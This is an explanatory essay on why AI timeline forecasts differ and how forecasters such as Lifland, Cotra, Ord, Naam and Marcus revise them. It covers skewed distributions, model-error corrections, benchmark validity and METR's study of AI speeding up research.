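Milestone forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates. In December 2025, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. With distributions like this, subtracting one event's median date from another's does not give the median time between them.

Suppose the first milestone has a 60% chance of taking two years and otherwise takes six, and the step from there to the second milestone has the same odds, independently of the first. Each step has a median of two years. But the chance that both take two years is 36%, so the median time to the second milestone is eight years. Subtracting the first milestone's median from the second's gives six years for the step between them, three times that step's true median.

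Greenblatt forecast two milestones: AI that is worth more to AI research than all the human researchers, and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. His median dates for them were about 3.5 years apart, but he expected a median wait of only about 1.75 years between them if the first arrived before 2035. This was partly because he thought an early first milestone would make the second follow faster. A forecaster surprised by the timing of the first milestone should therefore re-estimate the whole distribution for the second instead of adding a fixed gap.

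Skew also makes it easy to compare the wrong numbers. In a distribution with a long late tail, the most likely year comes before the median. In January 2026 several newspapers reported a long delay in the Project's forecasts after comparing AI 2027's dates, which represented the most likely year, with a new median. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but counting from 2027 would give about three and a half.

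A surprise can make a forecast more uncertain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast for the Automated Coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that slow progress might widen the forecast. Later dates spread the probability over more years, and computing power and staff would also be growing more slowly in those years.

### Model errors and deliberate slowdowns

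Lifland's own forecasts have been later than his model's output. In April 2025, one version of the Project's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030. Errors found later that year supported this caution. In December, he moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible training data shortage. In August 2026, he again added time for both reasons, though he thought the current model needed a smaller allowance than the 2025 one because the Project had tested it more thoroughly.

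Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster on the August update, made a similar correction to probabilities. The model gave him 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60% and 80%. One way to arrive at such numbers is to assume that the model has an 80% chance of being roughly right, and that if it is wrong, the chances are only 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. The weighted averages are 60% and 80%. A forecaster who makes the correction this way can shrink it as the model passes tests, but would have no clear reason to change a fixed number of extra years.

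Since August the Project has also explicitly made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had suggested that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of its members had been leaving those delays out. Small differences between the August medians and earlier ones may therefore come from the change of definition. Greenblatt's numbers include ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive measures to slow AI down, so they aren't exactly comparable to the Project's.

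A forecast of what will actually happen has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028 if development continues at full speed, but only a 10% chance if there is a deliberate slowdown. If the chance of such a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 38%. If a slowdown did occur and the milestone did not arrive by mid-2028, graders could not count that against the forecast that assumed full speed.

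## Why forecasters revise by different amounts on the same evidence

Forecasters saw METR's November study of Anthropic on the same day but drew very different conclusions from it. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own forecasts. Other forecasters expected AGI around the middle of the century and kept that forecast through months of unexpectedly good benchmark results.

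### The spread in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May round. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

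The panel has underestimated results on recent benchmarks. Todd, a member, forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, more than most of the others expected. The best score was 94% by September. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

Panelists have changed their minds only a little. The institute asked them in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. After the same nine months of news, 15% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times had raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% had lowered it by more than one.

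The Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" seems to have moved the other way. The question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. At the end of August 2025, the median forecast was 19 April 2027. By 26 July 2026, the median shown on Metaculus's list of questions had moved 16 months later, to 23 August 2028.

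The later median doesn't mean forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of the forecast's probability fell before late July 2026, and no system had qualified by then. Someone who learned nothing else would have moved the median to around 2029. The actual median was earlier, so other news probably pulled it forward. The crowd had also changed, and an aggregate forecast can move solely because different people are forecasting (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, 2026).

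Metaculus also has a harder question, on the "first general AI system". According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can use text, images and audio to try to expose it. It must also do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car. The Metaculus median was September 2032 in a copy Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and October 2032 in July.

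Two other forecasts show how widely the forecast milestones vary. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI, a milestone called Superhuman AI Researcher. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

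| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

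### What the milestone requires

The Forecasting Research Institute set a high bar for AGI. A commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

The date therefore depends on the slowest occupation. If there were 50 such occupations and each independently had a 95% chance of meeting the standard by 2035, the chance that all 50 would meet it would be only 8%. Progress in different occupations is linked, which raises that figure, but a forecaster can still be very optimistic about most jobs and doubt that AGI in this sense is near. A surprise in coding hardly changes the forecast date unless it is also evidence about the slowest occupations. Lifland's milestone covers one field that relies heavily on coding, so the same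 surprise should change its forecast date much more.

The 2050 median also leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at around 2057. This is only approximate because it combines median answers to separate questions.

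Small changes in wording matter for narrower milestones too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of a similar milestone by 2040. Different people answered the two surveys, but the panel's question also counted AI that substantially assisted with a solution.

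### Prior belief

People who start with different probabilities will revise them by different amounts, even if they agree on how strong the evidence is. They might agree, for example, that a study's results are ten times as likely if AI is already greatly speeding up research as if it isn't.

| Probability before the study | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 29% | 25 points |
| 50% | 91% | 41 points |
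| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

Mowshowitz had made large revisions to his forecasts before METR's study because of what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. He thinks people who were shocked by the study should have revised theirs months earlier. He now puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Lifland's team calculates that METR's estimates imply AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They updated by running the model many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

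A result this unlikely under a model is also evidence against the model. Suppose the team had thought the model had an 80% chance of being roughly right, and that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. Seeing the speed-up would raise the probability that the model is wrong from 20% to 56%. February 2027 therefore deserves less weight than a date from a model that had predicted the result. The team has started looking for what went wrong in its model but has no firm conclusions yet.

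Forecasters also disagreed about how strong the evidence was. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment. METR also cautioned that its index covers easy-to-verify tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much". A forecaster who started at 50% that AI was speeding up research would rise to 91% if they considered the results ten times as likely in that case, but only to 67% if they considered them twice as likely.

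### Best or worst performance

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by the best things it does and others by the worst. Every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks, so people who look at the worst results see little progress, while those who look at the best see records falling constantly. If AI solves open mathematics problems in a given year but can't organise a wedding, both groups see what they expected.

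The right standard depends on the use. If proofs are easy to check, one correct proof settles a mathematical question, however many attempts failed before it. A chatbot that talks to millions of people can do serious harm in one bad conversation, so its worst behaviour matters more.

Coey also gives a simple model of work in which output is the product of how well each task is done. In a job with three tasks, a person who does each at a quality of 0.8 produces an output of 0.51. An AI system that does two of the tasks at 0.95 and the third at 0.2 produces 0.18 alone. If a person takes over the third task, the output is 0.72. When the AI improves to 0.99 on its two good tasks, the joint output rises to 0.78, but the AI alone still produces less than 0.20.

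Someone waiting for AI to do the whole job would see almost no change, while an employer who could divide up the work would already have gained a lot. Coey concludes that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator, because by the time AI matches people at its weakest task, it will be far ahead of them on the others. This argument is weaker for jobs that are hard to divide, because an employer can't hand over only the tasks AI does well.

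### How far benchmarks track the milestone

Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ mainly over what benchmarks show. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 when Epoch AI described their disagreement. Erdil has argued that AGI is decades away, and Ord gives 2045 as Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work. A forecaster can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off, because most of the work of reaching AGI may remain even when scores are high.

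In the AI Digest survey, respondents with short AGI timelines generally forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but were about as accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The 2025 scores therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's view of AGI.

Forecasters can accept the same RE-Bench score but revise by different amounts because they disagree about how much of AI research benchmarks measure. RE-Bench's machine learning problems provide quick feedback and require little juggling of tasks, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Suppose a milestone requires two abilities that develop in parallel, and benchmarks measure only the first. A forecaster who expects the first ability in 2029 and the second in 2045 would expect the milestone in 2045. If new scores lead them to expect the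 first ability in 2027, their forecast for the milestone stays at 2045. A forecaster who thinks benchmarks measure everything that matters would move the milestone from 2029 to 2027.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also have trouble with this step, acknowledging in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo revised this kind of judgment in April when he cut his estimate from three years to one.

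### Cotra on early milestones

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted in January. A mechanical update would apply that speed-up to all her forecasts. At 40% faster, the progress she had expected to take 16 months would happen in the 11.5 months from mid-January to the end of December. Her new probability for any event by December 2026 would be the probability she gave in January for the same event by May 2027.

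She declined to do this for her most extreme forecasts, partly because her graded tasks favoured AI. The large milestone she cares about is what she now calls parity, when the leading AI company would be better off losing all its human technical staff than its AI agents. Beating a Pokémon game early is weak evidence about parity. She didn't take this as a reason to rule parity out, though, and her view in Planned Obsolescence is that an intelligence explosion could still happen in 2026.

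METR's study of Anthropic measured something much closer to parity. Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already passed its own "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that threshold as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Cotra also said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. A forecaster can consistently give this evidence more weight than ten early tasks, because research speed bears directly on whether a company still needs its researchers. To improve the debate, Cotra asked for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", but she did not specify a particular result.

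### Naam on compounding

Ramez Naam doubts that AI's contribution to research is compounding fast enough for an intelligence explosion. He points to the gap between benchmark trends and OpenAI's and Google's data on real research work. AI can help researchers a great deal without setting off an explosion, because progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research *m* times faster, but the next doubling requires *k* times as much research. The next doubling then takes *k*/*m* times as long as the last. If *k* is 1.3 and *m* is 1.5, a 12-month doubling is followed by doublings of about 10 and 9 months. If *m* is 1.2, the next two take about 13 and 14 months. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

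METR's figure of 1.9 times the earlier pace could reflect either compounding or a one-time jump. The Indian Express reports that METR found AI's contribution was growing over time, which is evidence for compounding. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But it also judged that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Naam's data come from different companies, so METR and Naam could both be right about the companies they studied.

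Naam doesn't appear to have named a result that would change his mind, but his argument implies one. He would lose his main evidence if the amount of real research work that AI does at OpenAI and Google began to grow as fast as benchmark scores.

### Marcus on 50% success

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praises METR's tasks as carefully built but objects to rating models by the tasks they get right half the time. One task, writing code that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts almost 24 hours on average. A bank using a model that succeeds on half of such tasks would need someone to find the failures.

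Rob Wiblin explains in a July episode for 80,000 Hours that METR reports the 50% level because its estimates are most precise there. Repeated attempts can't make up for all the failures, because models fail about a third of the tasks at their 50% horizon every time. If a model always completes another third and completes the rest half the time, three attempts at each task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to 63%, and no number of attempts would raise it above 67%.

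Marcus's objection is therefore strong against treating a 50% horizon as the length of job that AI can take over. His own forecasts should be judged separately. Todd notes that Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", and that AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. That counts against Marcus's judgment about mathematics, but solving a problem once doesn't show the reliability he was asking for. He doesn't seem to have named a success rate that would satisfy him.

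### Ord on broad distributions

Ord thinks forecasters should spread their probability widely instead of choosing between short and long timelines. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 years to 100. One reason he gives is that well-informed people disagree, so a narrow forecast requires great confidence that the others are wrong. Another is that many of those people have broad distributions themselves. For example, Kokotajlo's forecast with a median of 2030 had an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050.

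A forecaster with a broad distribution can still revise a lot in response to evidence. Suppose someone gives equal weight to three views, which put the chance of a milestone by 2030 at 80%, 40% and 10%, for an average of 43%. Compared with the third view, the first makes a new result four times as likely and the second makes it twice as likely. After the result, the weights become 57%, 29% and 14%, and the average rises to 59%, even though each view still gives the same chance of the milestone.

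The case for equal weights has weakened as forecasts have resolved. Todd's grading found that the more cautious groups underestimated recent progress the most. That is a reason to trust them less about the next year or two, but a weaker reason to trust them less about AGI, because forecasters with short timelines in the AI Digest survey were about as accurate on benchmarks as those with long ones. Ord also wrote before METR's November study. He names no result that would narrow his range and thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved until transformative AI is almost here.

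### What an observation could settle

Some of these disagreements would disappear if everyone answered the same question. Ord's 2038 and the expert panel's 2050 refer to different milestones, so the 12-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree about AI. The institute's post even describes AGI in two ways. The main text requires 90th-percentile performance in every non-physical occupation, while a footnote requires top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

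Forecasters can disagree even when they answer the same question. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were far apart. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. The definition hadn't changed, so these revisions narrowed a real difference in their expectations.

| Disagreement | What could settle it |
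|---|---|
| Lifland and Mowshowitz on the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Whether a leading company could do without its human researchers by the end of 2027 |
| Naam and Lifland on compounding | Whether research keeps getting faster over the next several models, on real work as well as tests |
| Lifland and Erdil on benchmarks | Whether AI agents improve at long, messy jobs as fast as they do on benchmarks |
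| Marcus and METR on the 50% horizon | Measured horizons at 99% would show how far reliability lags, but the right standard depends on the use |
| Ord and the expert panel on dates | A forecast from each for the same milestone |

The observations in the first three rows are harder to make than they look. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to find out whether it could manage without them, so graders would have to rely on indirect evidence. Mowshowitz also gives 2027 a substantial chance, so the outcome would only slightly favour one forecaster over the other. To test the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil, forecasters on both sides could record predictions about AI agents that run a shop or a café over several months, which is closer to ordinary work than any of the 2025 survey's benchmarks.

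The forecast by Lifland and colleagues may also go untested, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown and they are calling for a pause.
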